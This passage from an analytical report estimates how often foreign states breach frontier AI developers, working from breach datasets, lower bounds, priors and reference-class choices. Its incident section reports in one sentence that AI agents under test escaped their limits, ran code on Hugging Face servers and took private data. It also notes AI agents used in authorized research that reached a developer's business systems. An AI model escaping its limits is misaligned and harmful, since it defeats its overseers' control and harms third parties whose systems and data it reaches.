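| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6,060 | 27% | 2.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 718 | 11% | 0.9% |
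| Northern America | 8,426 | 3% | 0.25% |

With the regional share, the estimate for an American information company falls from 1.3% a year to 0.25%, or from about 7% to just over 1% over five years. Verizon publishes no share for American information companies, but it can be estimated crudely by raising the regional 3% by a factor of about 1.2, the ratio of the share for information companies to the share for the whole dataset (16% against 13%). That gives a share of 3.7% and an estimate of 0.3% a year. This method assumes that information companies attract spies to the same relative degree in every region, which is doubtful because of telecom carriers alone.

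The regional differences are partly real. Verizon attributes Asia's high share both to geopolitics and to which organizations there send it cases. The American share is low partly because the region has so much recorded crime. Verizon's analysts acknowledge that their dataset has long tilted toward North America, and they have been recruiting contributors elsewhere.

Verizon's recruiting of partners can change the worldwide espionage share on its own. In the 2026 data, Northern America accounts for 47% of the breaches with a known region, and the four regional espionage shares, weighted by number of breaches, average about 17%. If Northern America had accounted for 70%, with every regional share unchanged, the average would have been about 11%. An analyst comparing an edition with that mix to the 2026 one would see the espionage share rise by about half, even if Verizon had only added partners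 in Europe and Asia.

### Company size

The next table shows the effect of firm size. Each estimate is the 9.3% for a typical firm, times Cyentia's multiple for that size, times 13%, the share of all breaches that are espionage.

| Annual revenue | Multiple of the median | Chance of an incident in a year | Espionage product, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
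| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46 | 32.2% | 4.2% |

Revenue tiers are a poor fit for companies growing as fast as AI developers, some of which have moved up a tier within two years. If a developer's revenue grows from $5 billion to $20 billion, its estimated risk doubles on the day revenue passes $10 billion. But spies' interest depends on what the developer's models can do, which may have changed long before its revenue did, or may not have changed at all.

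The table also understates the effect of size, because it applies the same espionage share to every tier. The 2026 DBIR records no espionage at firms known to be small, and excluding them raises the share for the rest from 13% to about 19%, if motives are missing equally often in each group. At 19%, the product for a company with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion is 4.4%.

Multiplying the information sector's ratio of 1.55 by the 2.49 for a large firm would count some of the effect of size twice, because a sector's ratio already reflects the size of the companies in it. The model could in principle estimate a ratio for large information companies directly, but the published study doesn't give one.

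The multiples also change over time. According to IRIS's key findings, the annual chance for companies above $100 billion has fallen by 50% since 2008, but the body of the study says it has fallen by a third. These figures conflict, but either way the gap between the largest firms and small ones has been narrowing.

### Firms with no recorded incident

IRIS's denominator affects the estimate more than any of these choices. It counts only organizations with a recorded incident, so Cyentia calls the result an upper bound. Earlier editions also published a lower bound, but the 2025 edition dropped it.

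A rough calculation shows how small that denominator is. About 3,000 incidents a quarter is 12,000 a year. If each hit a different organization, a 9.3% probability would imply about 130,000 organizations, but the United States alone has about six million firms with employees. Dividing 12,000 incidents by six million gives 0.2%, which is still too high for an American firm because some of the victims are in other countries.

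In 2016, Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, divided more than 12,000 incidents from Advisen's collection, which is now Zywave's, by the number of American firms and got 0.21%. Cyentia's 9.3%, from a later version of the same collection, is about 44 times as high. Even 0.21% may be too high as an annual rate. Applied to six million firms, it gives 12,600 incidents, roughly the size of his whole sample, which took about a decade to accumulate. If the figure covers that whole period, the annual rate is closer to 0.02%. A 2022 review by Daniel Woods and Lukas Walter covered 48 studies of how often people and organizations fall victim. Anyone comparing two published rates should first check which people or organizations the denominators count.

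Leaving out firms that have never had a recorded incident changes the estimated rate little for giant companies, because nearly all of them have had one. Suppose 57 of 60 giant companies are in the incident database, and 18 have an incident this year. The rate is 32% of the companies in the database and 30% of all 60. The difference is much larger for small firms. If there are a million of them, 20,000 are in the database, and 1,000 have an incident this year, the rate is 5% of those in the database but 0.1% of all small firms.

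IRIS provides evidence of this pattern. Companies above $100 billion have 620 times as many incidents as their share of all firms counted by Dun & Bradstreet would predict, and those below $10 million have about half as many, a gap of more than a thousandfold. In the estimates that leave out firms with no recorded incidents, the gap between the same two tiers is only sixfold. (In one passage Cyentia describes the 620 as incidents per company, but that can't be right, since twenty such companies would then account for more than a year's incidents worldwide.) The two gaps differ partly because the smaller one compares probabilities, which count a large company with five incidents once, while the larger one counts all five. But most of the difference must come from the millions of small firms that the sixfold estimates leave out.

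A frontier AI developer with revenue in the tens of billions should be compared with the largest firms, so the worst flaw in the 9.3% figure hardly affects it. The rate for a young laboratory with a few hundred employees is harder to estimate, because its own record is short and IRIS's method inflates the rate most for small firms. But adding the millions of firms that the method leaves out to the denominator would make the comparison worse, because they are mostly restaurants, builders and shops that don't interest intelligence services.

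### Which choice matters most

The table shows how much each choice changes the estimate when the others stay fixed. The middle column compares the highest and lowest figures above. It excludes mining, whose 1% share is a single case, and the four sectors with no recorded espionage. The last column includes only options an analyst might reasonably consider for a large American developer.

| Choice | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, all firms | The same, for a large American developer |
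|---|---|---|
| Denominator: firms with a recorded incident, or all firms | 44 | about 1 |
| Espionage share by sector | 36 (healthcare to utilities) | 3 (professional to information) |
| Espionage share by region | 12 | 5 (Northern America, or information worldwide) |
| Edition of the DBIR (2024 to 2026), for manufacturing | 7 | 7 |
| Revenue tier | 6 | 2 ($1–10 billion to $10–100 billion) |
| Incident chance by sector | 3 | 1.3 (information to manufacturing) |

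The denominator matters most across all firms, but for a large developer it matters least and the espionage share matters most. Classifying such a company as information rather than manufacturing makes a 30% difference to the chance of an incident, while the choice of region or edition changes the espionage share by a factor of five to seven. Working out that share for large American technology companies would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the incident figures.

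Except for the largest firms, these products are all lower than the rates from lists of named companies. The Information product of 1.3% is less than a third of the 4.3% for any foothold at ten large technology companies, and about an eighth of the 11% from the FBI's count of transport contractors. Both lists consist of companies that a foreign state had some reason to break into, which probably explains much of the difference.

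## Is a sector's espionage share a lower bound?

Multiplying an espionage share by an incident probability gives a figure that depends heavily on the analyst's choices. A more modest approach is to treat the share as a lower bound. Datasets probably miss more espionage than crime, because spies try to stay hidden while extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid. Intelligence services also want what frontier AI developers have more than what most software companies have. So if espionage accounts for 16% of recorded breaches in the Information sector, the true share for an AI developer should be at least 16%.

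Because that 16% is a share of breaches, not a yearly rate, it can't be a lower bound on the yearly chance of a state breach. At best, it is a lower bound on the chance that spies were behind a breach that has already happened, and even that depends on how well the dataset records ordinary crime.

### Recorded shares and true shares

Let E be the true yearly rate of espionage breaches per firm in some class, and C the true rate of all other breaches. A dataset records a fraction p of the espionage breaches and a fraction q of the others. So:

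recorded espionage breaches per firm-year = pE

recorded other breaches per firm-year = qC

recorded odds of espionage = pE / qC = (p/q) × (E/C)

A sector's recorded espionage share is a lower bound on the true share only if p, the fraction of espionage breaches that the dataset records, is no larger than q, the fraction of other breaches that it records. The odds are the number of espionage breaches for each breach of any other kind, so a share of 16% means odds of 16 to 84, or 0.19. If there were E espionage breaches and C others, the true odds are E/C and the recorded odds are (p/q) × (E/C). The two match if p equals q, even if the dataset misses nine tenths of all breaches. The recorded share is too low if p is smaller than q and too high if p is larger.

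Spies try to hide, which is a reason to think that p is small. But the argument for a lower bound requires p to be smaller than q, and many criminal breaches go unrecorded too. The true odds are the recorded odds multiplied by q/p.

| How often the dataset records espionage, compared with other breaches | True share if the recorded share is 16% (Information, worldwide) | True share if the recorded share is 3% (Northern America, all industries) |
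|---|---|---|
| A quarter as often | 43% | 11% |
| Half as often | 28% | 6% |
| Equally often | 16% | 3% |
| Twice as often | 9% | 1.5% |
| Four times as often | 5% | 0.8% |

### Counting espionage breaches per firm

A lower bound on the yearly rate is easier to get, because it doesn't depend on q. Since p can't be more than 1, pE can't be more than E, so recorded espionage breaches per firm-year are a lower bound on the class's true rate, however badly the dataset records crime. This holds on two conditions.

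The floor depends on correct attributions, because every criminal breach mislabeled as espionage raises the count. Suppose a dataset records 10 espionage breaches in a year among 1,000 firms, which gives a floor of 1%. If criminals were behind three of them, the floor is really 0.7%. A planner who cares about states also has to remove theft for commercial rivals, which Verizon codes as espionage too. The count should include only breaches with both a state attacker and an espionage motive, because about 28% of the incidents involving state-sponsored actors in Verizon's 2025 edition had a financial motive. Anyone can look for these breaches in the VCDB, since its coders can enter the attacker and the motive separately.

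The denominator also has to include every firm in the class. Dividing by only the firms that have had an incident, as IRIS does, can push the result above the true rate. Including firms that the dataset doesn't cover makes the lower bound lower, but it remains valid.

Ten breaches in 1,000 firm-years may also reflect an unlucky year, so an analyst can be 95% confident only that the underlying recorded rate is above about 0.5%. The ten large technology companies had three known state intrusions in 70 firm-years, a rate of 4.3%, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 1.2%. All three intrusions were at Microsoft, so counting companies instead of intrusions reduces the lower bound to less than 0.1% a year.

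### How ransomware lowers the share

The espionage share can fall even when spies cause as many breaches as before. If spies cause 10 breaches a year among 1,000 firms and other attackers cause 50, the espionage share is 17%. If the other breaches then double, an analyst using the share as a lower bound would reduce that bound to 9%, although the espionage rate is still 1% a year.

Ransomware has had this effect in Verizon's reports, where it was present in 32% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 44% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. If the number of other breaches had stayed constant, the rise from 32% to 48% would have cut the share of every other kind by about a quarter.

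Part of that rise may come from better recording of ransomware, because criminals publish the names only of victims who refuse to pay. In Verizon's 2025 edition, 64% of victims didn't pay, up from 50% two years earlier, and Verizon's latest figure is 69%. As refusals increase, more names appear on the criminals' websites, so q rises and the espionage share falls even if the amounts of spying and crime stay the same.

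Across Verizon's whole dataset, the espionage share fell from 17% in the 2025 edition to 13% in 2026. The four-point rise in ransomware's share would account for only about one point of that drop. As with manufacturers, the number of breaches with a known espionage motive rose between the two editions, from about 1,370 to about 2,360. Much of that increase may reflect Verizon's larger collection, but it is still hard to reconcile with treating the share as a lower bound that has fallen.

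### An upper bound times a share

IRIS's 9.3% chance of an incident is an upper-bound estimate. Multiplying it by a low espionage share doesn't give a bound in either direction, so the result isn't necessarily cautious.

If 9.3% is an upper bound on the annual breach rate and 13% is a lower bound on the espionage share, their product, 1.2% a year, could be higher or lower than the true espionage rate. For example, if the true breach rate is 5%, the espionage rate is 1.5% when the true share is 30% and 0.75% when it is 15%.

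The Cyentia Institute calls 9.3% an upper bound because the denominator is small, but the numerator includes only incidents that became public. If half of all incidents at those firms stay secret, their true chance of having one is well above 9.3%.

Multiplying two lower bounds does give a lower bound. If we treat Romanosky's 0.21% for all American firms as a lower bound on the breach rate, multiplying it by 13% gives about 0.03% a year, or one firm in 3,700. This is a valid lower bound only if p is no larger than q, and it is too low to affect anyone's security budget.

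### When datasets record spies better than criminals

For datasets built from public records, p is probably smaller than q, because a company whose designs are stolen can often stay quiet and public filings seldom identify the attacker. The Senate inquiry found similar underreporting among military contractors, who reported only two of at least 20 state-linked intrusions.

Some of Verizon's evidence supports the same conclusion. In its 2025 edition, attackers disclosed 96% of the breaches for which Verizon knew how the breach came to light, and only 204 surfaced another way. In breaches that the attackers didn't announce, the median intruder had been inside for 24 days, while the BRICKSTORM intruders averaged 393 days. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data and that ransomware may be overrepresented.

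But Verizon doesn't rely only on public records. Its contributors in 2026 include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (which oversees cleared contractors), the European Union's computer emergency team and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Agencies like these learn of state intrusions that the victims never announce. Other contributors, such as the US Secret Service and several insurers, see mostly crime. Verizon doesn't publish how many cases each contributor supplied, so outsiders can't tell which group has more influence on the figures.

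A group called UNC3886, which Verizon's chronology links to China, broke into Singapore's telecom operators. David Koh, head of the country's Cyber Security Agency, describes in Verizon's 2026 edition how the operators detected the group and notified the authorities. More than 100 people from at least six agencies then worked on the response. A government investigation like this leaves far better records than there would be for the theft of one mailbox at a small accounting firm.

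What investigators focus on can also change the balance between p and q. The Cyentia Institute found that growth in publicly reported incidents stalled from 2013, the year Mandiant published its report on a Chinese military hacking unit. It attributes this partly to attackers becoming more discreet and partly to investigators concentrating on state-style intruders instead of ordinary criminals. If so, q fell relative to p for several years.

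Quiet crimes are probably very unlikely to be recorded, especially at small firms. In the 2025 edition, ransomware was involved in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses but 39% at larger organizations. This may be because a small firm can hardly miss that its files are locked but may never notice that someone copied its passwords, though criminals may also prefer to extort small firms.

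Verizon's editorial choices also affect p and q. The company sampled the ransomware cases for its 2025 edition, which lowered q. For the 2026 edition, it collected more espionage and extortion cases in bulk, which raised p and q by unknown amounts.

The share can be too high even when spies hide well. Suppose spies cause 100 breaches and criminals cause 1,000, of which 400 are ransomware attacks and 600 are quiet thefts. The true espionage share is 9%. The dataset's contributors learn of 33 of the espionage breaches, 280 of the ransomware attacks and 30 of the quiet thefts. The editors then keep half the ransomware cases, leaving 140. Espionage now makes up 33 of the 203 breaches in the dataset, or 16%. Spies are much less likely than ransomware groups to be noticed, but the dataset still includes 33% of espionage breaches (p) and only 17% of criminal ones (q).

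The ratio p/q can also change quickly. The espionage share of all breaches almost tripled in the 2025 edition, from about 6% to 17%, partly because Verizon's contributors changed. If p/q had tripled, that would explain the whole increase without any change in espionage. Verizon's share is therefore not a reliable lower bound, even for the sector it describes. A share calculated from the VCDB is a better candidate, though it is based on far fewer cases.

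### Are AI developers breached at least as often as their class?

A lower bound on a class's average breach rate also applies to an AI developer only if the developer's own rate is at least that average. Let a be the number of attempts state spies make on the developer, divided by the average number of attempts on firms in the class. Let d be the chance that an attempt on the developer succeeds, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds across the whole class. The developer's rate is a × d times the class average, so the lower bound applies only if a × d is at least 1.

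There are good reasons to think that a is well above 1 for most classes, because model weights are valuable and AI developers also hold a great deal of other companies' information. Verizon found that when employees broke their employers' data rules by sending material to outside AI services, source code was the most common type, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. Over the same year, the share of employees who regularly use AI on their work devices rose from 15% to 45%. These figures cover AI services in general, so they don't measure how much of this material reaches any one frontier developer. But a spy service that got into a popular developer might read code from thousands of companies without breaking into any of them. Nobody has published a count of state attempts against AI developers alongside one for other software companies, so the size of a is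 a matter of judgment.

A well-defended developer could have a d far below 1. In the 2025 edition, 70% of espionage breaches began when attackers exploited a software flaw. A young company that has few old devices and patches quickly could avoid many of these. If it blocked all of them, and the spies didn't try anything else, d would be 0.3. The floor would then apply only if the developer attracted more than three times as many attempts as the average firm.

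No company is likely to do that well. Of 17 serious flaws in network edge devices that Verizon studied, 9 were already on the American government's list of exploited flaws by the day they were published. Verizon's 2026 edition also found that 60% to 70% of the flaws on that list were still open a week after detection, however mature the organization. Spies who find one way in closed can also try another, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. If a developer blocked half of the exploitation attempts, d would be 0.65, and a would need to be only about 1.5. RAND's work on securing weights suggests that developers' defenses are far from good enough to make d tiny, at least against the most capable states.

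Whether this assumption holds depends as much on the choice of class as on the developer's defenses. An AI developer almost certainly faces more espionage than the average American firm, since that average includes millions of restaurants and builders. It is much less certain to exceed the 4.3% average of the ten technology companies, because it could resemble the nine with no known intrusions. Narrowing the class to prime targets raises the floor from near zero to a useful level, but makes it less certain that the floor applies to the developer.

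An espionage share is harder to carry over to AI developers than an espionage rate. If AI developers attract more spies than their sector, their espionage rate is higher, but their espionage share may not be, because rich, famous companies attract criminals too. Suppose firms in a class have an espionage rate of 1% and a rate of 5% for other breaches, so that the true espionage share is 17%. A developer that attracts three times as much espionage and six times as much crime has rates of 3% and 30%, so its espionage share is only 9%.

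### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on problems like this, in which no number of cases would be enough to determine a quantity. In his approach, called partial identification, the analyst reports every value that fits the data under assumptions they are willing to defend, then shows how the range narrows with each further assumption. Analysts usually add assumptions until the data give a single number, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

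The breaches with unknown motives in Verizon's dataset are a simple example. The 2026 edition has 22,625 breaches, and 13% of the 18,175 with a known motive were espionage, or about 2,360. The espionage share of all recorded breaches is therefore 10% if none of the other 4,450 were espionage, and 30% if all of them were. Applying the published 13% to all breaches assumes that the unknown motives are distributed like the known ones.

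Mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, make up about 8% of breaches. They have no motive, so they are probably among the 4,450, and they certainly aren't espionage. If so, removing them lowers the top of the range to 22%. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives 11% to 33%. The two ranges overlap so much that the fall in the published share from 17% to 13% could come entirely from differences in which breaches had no recorded motive.

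These ranges cover only recorded breaches. Estimating unrecorded ones requires assumptions about p and q. The next table applies such assumptions to the class of 1,000 firms with 10 recorded espionage breaches and 50 others in a year. It ignores random variation, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Espionage rate per firm-year | Espionage share |
|---|---|---|
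| Every attribution is correct | at least 1% | anything |
| The dataset records at least a quarter of each kind of breach | 1% to 4% | 5% to 44% |
| It records espionage no more often than other breaches | 1% to 4% | 17% to 44% |
| The developer's rate is at least the class average | at least 1% for the developer | anything for the developer |

The original argument relies on the third assumption, that espionage is no easier to record than crime. Only this assumption makes the recorded share of 17% a lower bound, but it does not constrain the rate. The last row has no upper limit because a developer could be breached far more often than the average firm in its class.

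The weakest lower-bound claim worth making rests on a count of breaches at named firms. For example, Russian and Chinese state groups broke into at least one of ten large American technology companies at least three times between April 2019 and March 2026. The yearly rate for companies like these was therefore probably above 1.2%. If the three intrusions count as one company's bad luck, the lower bound falls to 0.1% at most. Applying either figure to an AI developer requires arguing that states breach it at least as often as the average company on the list. Without that argument, the lower bound for the developer is zero, whatever its sector's espionage share.

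## How can sector figures be used as a prior?

The Information sector's estimate of 1.3% a year doesn't work as a lower bound for frontier AI developers, but it can be a starting point for a prior if the analyst states how much confidence to place in it. A lower bound is wrong if the true rate is below it. A prior is a weaker claim, a probability distribution over every rate the analyst considers possible before counting the firm's own evidence. Its average can be too high or too low, and new evidence can move it either way.

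### The gamma-Poisson model

Statisticians often revise a rate with the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that breaches arrive independently at a steady rate (the Poisson part) and describes the analyst's uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers. Two numbers fix the curve: its mean, m, and its weight in firm-years, b. After k breaches in n firm-years, the revised mean is:

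(mb + k) / (b + n)

The prior works like b imaginary firm-years that contained mb breaches, and the analyst adds the real years and breaches to them.

If m is 1.3% and six developers are observed for four years, n is 24 developer-years. Setting b = 24 adds 24 imaginary developer-years with 0.312 imaginary breaches. If none of the developers had a state breach, the estimate falls to 0.312 / 48, or 0.65%. If one did, it rises to 1.312 / 48, or 2.7%. A larger b would keep both estimates closer to 1.3%.

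| Weight of the prior (b) | 95% range before any evidence | Estimate after no breaches | Estimate after one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 firm-years | almost zero to 8% | 0.65% | 2.7% |
| 100 firm-years | 0.07% to 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 240 firm-years | 0.3% to 3.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

It's better to set b by how far the estimate moves under other reasonable choices of comparison firms than by the amount of data behind the sector figure. The amount of data would make b enormous, but more of it wouldn't reduce the main doubt, which is whether AI developers resemble Information companies at all. Estimates under the other choices ran from about 0.25% for an American information company to 4.2% for a company with revenue above $100 billion, which is close to the range for b = 100. A weight of b = 240 looks too high, because its range excludes the 4.3% found at ten large technology companies.

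The weight b affects how far the estimate moves but not the direction. At 1.3% a year, 24 firm-years should contain 0.31 breaches on average, so the estimate falls if the record contains no confirmed breaches and rises if it contains one or more.

### What a clean record proves

These calculations assume that every state breach at a developer becomes public. If only a fraction p of them do, each firm-year should count as p firm-years, and the formula becomes (mb + k) / (b + pn). At p = 1/4, the 24 firm-years count as six.

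| Weight of the prior (b) | No breaches, all would be known | No breaches, a quarter would be known | One breach, a quarter would be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 firm-years | 0.65% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 100 firm-years | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 240 firm-years | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

With b = 100, four years without a known breach lower the estimate from 1.3% to about 1.2%. Halving it would take 400 firm-years without a known breach, or 67 years for six developers. A known breach still counts in full, and it raises the estimate more when most breaches stay hidden, because others probably went undetected.

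Hidden breaches also make a clean record more likely. At a true rate of 10% a year, the chance of no known state breach in 24 firm-years is about 9% if every breach becomes public, and about 55% if a quarter do.

The 1.3% is based on recorded events. Correcting for the same one-in-four recording rate would raise it to about 5%, but IRIS's small denominator inflates it, and nobody knows which error is larger. For simplicity, the tables use 1.3% as an estimate of the true rate.

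### Security incidents at AI developers

To choose k, an analyst needs a list of past incidents at these companies. The main public cases up to early December 2026 are below. The list includes one supplier because its breach contributed to a later case.

| When | Victim | Attacker | What they took or reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Insider, convicted of economic espionage | Files on the hardware and software of its AI data centers |
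| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown outsider | Staff discussions about its technology |
| Early 2026 | Mercor, a supplier | Criminals | About 4 terabytes of data |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a supplier | A contractor's worker and a small group | Use of an unreleased model |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Insider, who denies spying for a government | Recordings of meetings |
| By October 2026 | OpenAI | Three insiders | Confidential research information |
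| October 2026 | Anthropic | Outside security researchers | Sales, staff and IT data |

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole model weights from a frontier AI developer. Weights have leaked after developers shared them with others. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. The French developer Mistral said in 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

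The Google case is the closest to confirmed theft for a foreign state. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former engineer of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or something it controls. But he was also pursuing his own business in China, and the conviction doesn't establish that an intelligence service sent him.

The OpenAI case is still before the courts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an encrypted recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room on September 30 and concluded that it had been there for about two days. The government charged an engineer, a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with intercepting conversations.

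Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), these included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. If so, the recording went on for weeks before anyone found the device.

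State involvement is disputed. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a court filing in which prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family urged the engineer to come home and join an AI initiative. He has pleaded not guilty to eavesdropping, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. The judge questioned whether he should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported his release in late November.

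No one has publicly linked the other insider case to a foreign state. Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees on October 1 for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization.

Anthropic's two cases both involved other companies' products. In April, a small group gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that a contractor's worker was involved, and that the group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits. The group had learned those habits from a criminal breach of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI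 models. When Anthropic confirmed its investigation, it had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The group could use the model, but nothing suggests that it copied the weights.

In October, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reported that AI agents had reached some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, attributes this to researchers at the security company Cathedral. It adds that Anthropic noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it and says they reached no source code or weights. The researchers weren't an adversary, so the case doesn't count toward k, but it suggests that a state could get into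 the same business systems without much trouble.

A list of victims also leaves out one of the year's largest incidents, because the developer's own software broke in. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attacker was not a state, a criminal or an insider.

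### Counting uncertain cases

On a strict reading, k is zero, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state intelligence service broke into one of these six developers and took something. But if an analyst counts Microsoft, which also trains AI models, as the sixth, k is at least two because of the state intrusions of 2023 and 2024. With b = 100, the estimate then rises to 2.7%.

An analyst can count an uncertain case as a fraction of a breach, equal to the probability that a state was behind it. If the uncertain cases add up to more than the 0.31 expected breaches, the developers' record raises the estimate instead of lowering it. If only a quarter of state breaches become public, the threshold drops to 0.08. Even a one in ten chance that a state was behind any of these cases should then raise the estimate slightly above 1.3%.

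Several things suggest p is low for these companies. The New York Times revealed the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum more than a year after it happened. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff considered the company's controls too lax to keep sensitive information about its technology from outsiders, including foreign governments. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), a Romanian account of the same investigation, says much of the company's code sat in one shared repository, where staff could read about projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights and that its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems.

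Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* summarizes a December Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* explains that a company at this level can fend off ordinary attacks but is exposed to spying by technologically advanced states. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against such threats. A company that can't keep out a capable intelligence service may well fail to notice it too, so four years without a confirmed breach are weak evidence of safety. The value of 1/4 for p is only an illustration, and nothing in the record rules out a lower one.

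### Mixing several classes

An analyst who can't decide between comparison classes can average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right comparison. Suppose the analyst gives 50% to the Information sector's figure of 1.3%, 35% to the 4.3% for ten technology companies, and 15% to the 11% from the FBI's count of transport contractors. The weighted average is 3.8%. The contractors have the smallest weight but contribute 1.65 points of that average, more than the Information sector does.

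The developers' record of 24 firm-years without a publicly known breach then changes the weights, because it is more likely under some rates than others. If the three rates are exact and every breach becomes public, the chance of such a record is 73% at the Information rate, 36% at the technology companies' rate and 7% at the contractors' rate. Multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling gives weights of 73%, 25% and 2%, and the average rate falls to 2.3%. If only a quarter of breaches become public, the weights change much less, to 57%, 33% and 10%, and the average is 3.2%.

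This method needs a comparable rate for each class of firm and a set of starting weights. The available rates are only roughly comparable, because they count different kinds of event. No dataset supplies the weights, so the analyst has to set them by judging which firms are similar in relevant ways.

The record is also a poor basis for weighting the comparison classes while it contains no breaches, because each year without one shifts weight toward the class with the lowest rate. If an analyst included wholesale trade, where Verizon shows no espionage, that class would gain weight every such year, even though wholesalers are a poor comparison for an AI laboratory. A single confirmed breach would then eliminate it, because its predicted rate is zero. The analyst therefore has to exclude implausible classes at the start.

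### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, which Cyentia's random-effects model also uses, pulls each class's rate toward the overall mean. In the gamma-Poisson model, the formula is the same as for updating a prior, but m and b come from the other classes instead of the analyst's judgment.

Suppose the overall mean is 2% and b is 100. The estimated rate for the ten technology companies, which had three intrusions in 70 firm-years, falls from 4.3% to (2 + 3) / (100 + 70), or 2.9%. The estimate for a class with the same raw rate and 1,000 firm-years would fall only to 4.1%.

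This approach is attractive because the data determine b. In the gamma model, the variance of the true rates across classes equals m / b, where m is the mean. If the classes differ a great deal, b is small and each class's estimate stays close to its own figure, but if they hardly differ beyond what chance would produce, b is large and all the estimates move toward the mean. A standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points around a mean of 2% gives b = 100. The AI developers can then be added as one more class. With no breaches in 24 firm-years, their estimate is 2 / 124, or 1.6%.

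Partial pooling needs consistent counts of espionage breaches and firm-years for a fair number of classes. Cyentia's data cover all kinds of incidents, not just espionage. VCDB cases combined with the Census Bureau's firm counts would come closest to what is needed, but each narrow industry has so few espionage cases that the estimate of b would be very uncertain.

It also assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one class to have a higher rate than another. That is hard to accept for AI developers, which hold something that foreign governments particularly want. Pulling them toward the average of all industries would remove the feature that makes them worth studying. The analyst could instead pool only classes that are known targets of espionage, such as chip designers, telecom carriers and defense contractors. The analyst could also let the mean depend on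 how attractive each class is to spies, but the datasets contain no measure of this.

### Choosing a class by model selection

Lawyers argue over reference classes too, because each side in a trial can pick the group that favors its case. Cheng's *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) proposes treating the choice of class as a choice between a simple statistical model and a complicated one. Too narrow a class makes chance look like a pattern, and too broad a class hides real differences. Statisticians already have criteria for comparing models that reward fit to the data and penalize complexity. His full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), suggests that such criteria would give the parties a concrete way to contest each other's statistics.

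In an invented example, large software firms have four espionage breaches in 100 firm-years, and small ones have two in 200. The analyst can use a single rate of 2% for all firms or separate rates of 4% and 1%. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard method for choosing between such models, is twice the number of estimated rates minus twice the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data. The analyst chooses the model with the lower score. The separate rates score lower by only 0.8, so the estimate for a large firm is 4%.

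If a coder had put one of the large firms in the wrong size class, and the true split is three and three, the criterion chooses the single rate by 1.3 and the large firm's estimate halves to 2%. With ten times as many firms and breaches in the same proportions, the criterion would choose separate rates with or without the error, and a single miscoded record would hardly matter. The method needs far more espionage cases than a narrow industry has in these datasets.

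Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model, so his proposal works only where the parties have put forward candidates and a court has to decide which is better. Two analysts who disagree about whether to use the Information sector or a list of named companies are in a similar position, if they can find data to test both.

The number and origin of the candidates also matter. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that these criteria can't correct for overfitting when someone designs a model after looking at the data, or considers too many models without a positive reason for each. Both problems arise here, because hand-picked lists suffer from hindsight and NAICS alone has about a thousand six-digit industries, which an analyst could split further by size and region.

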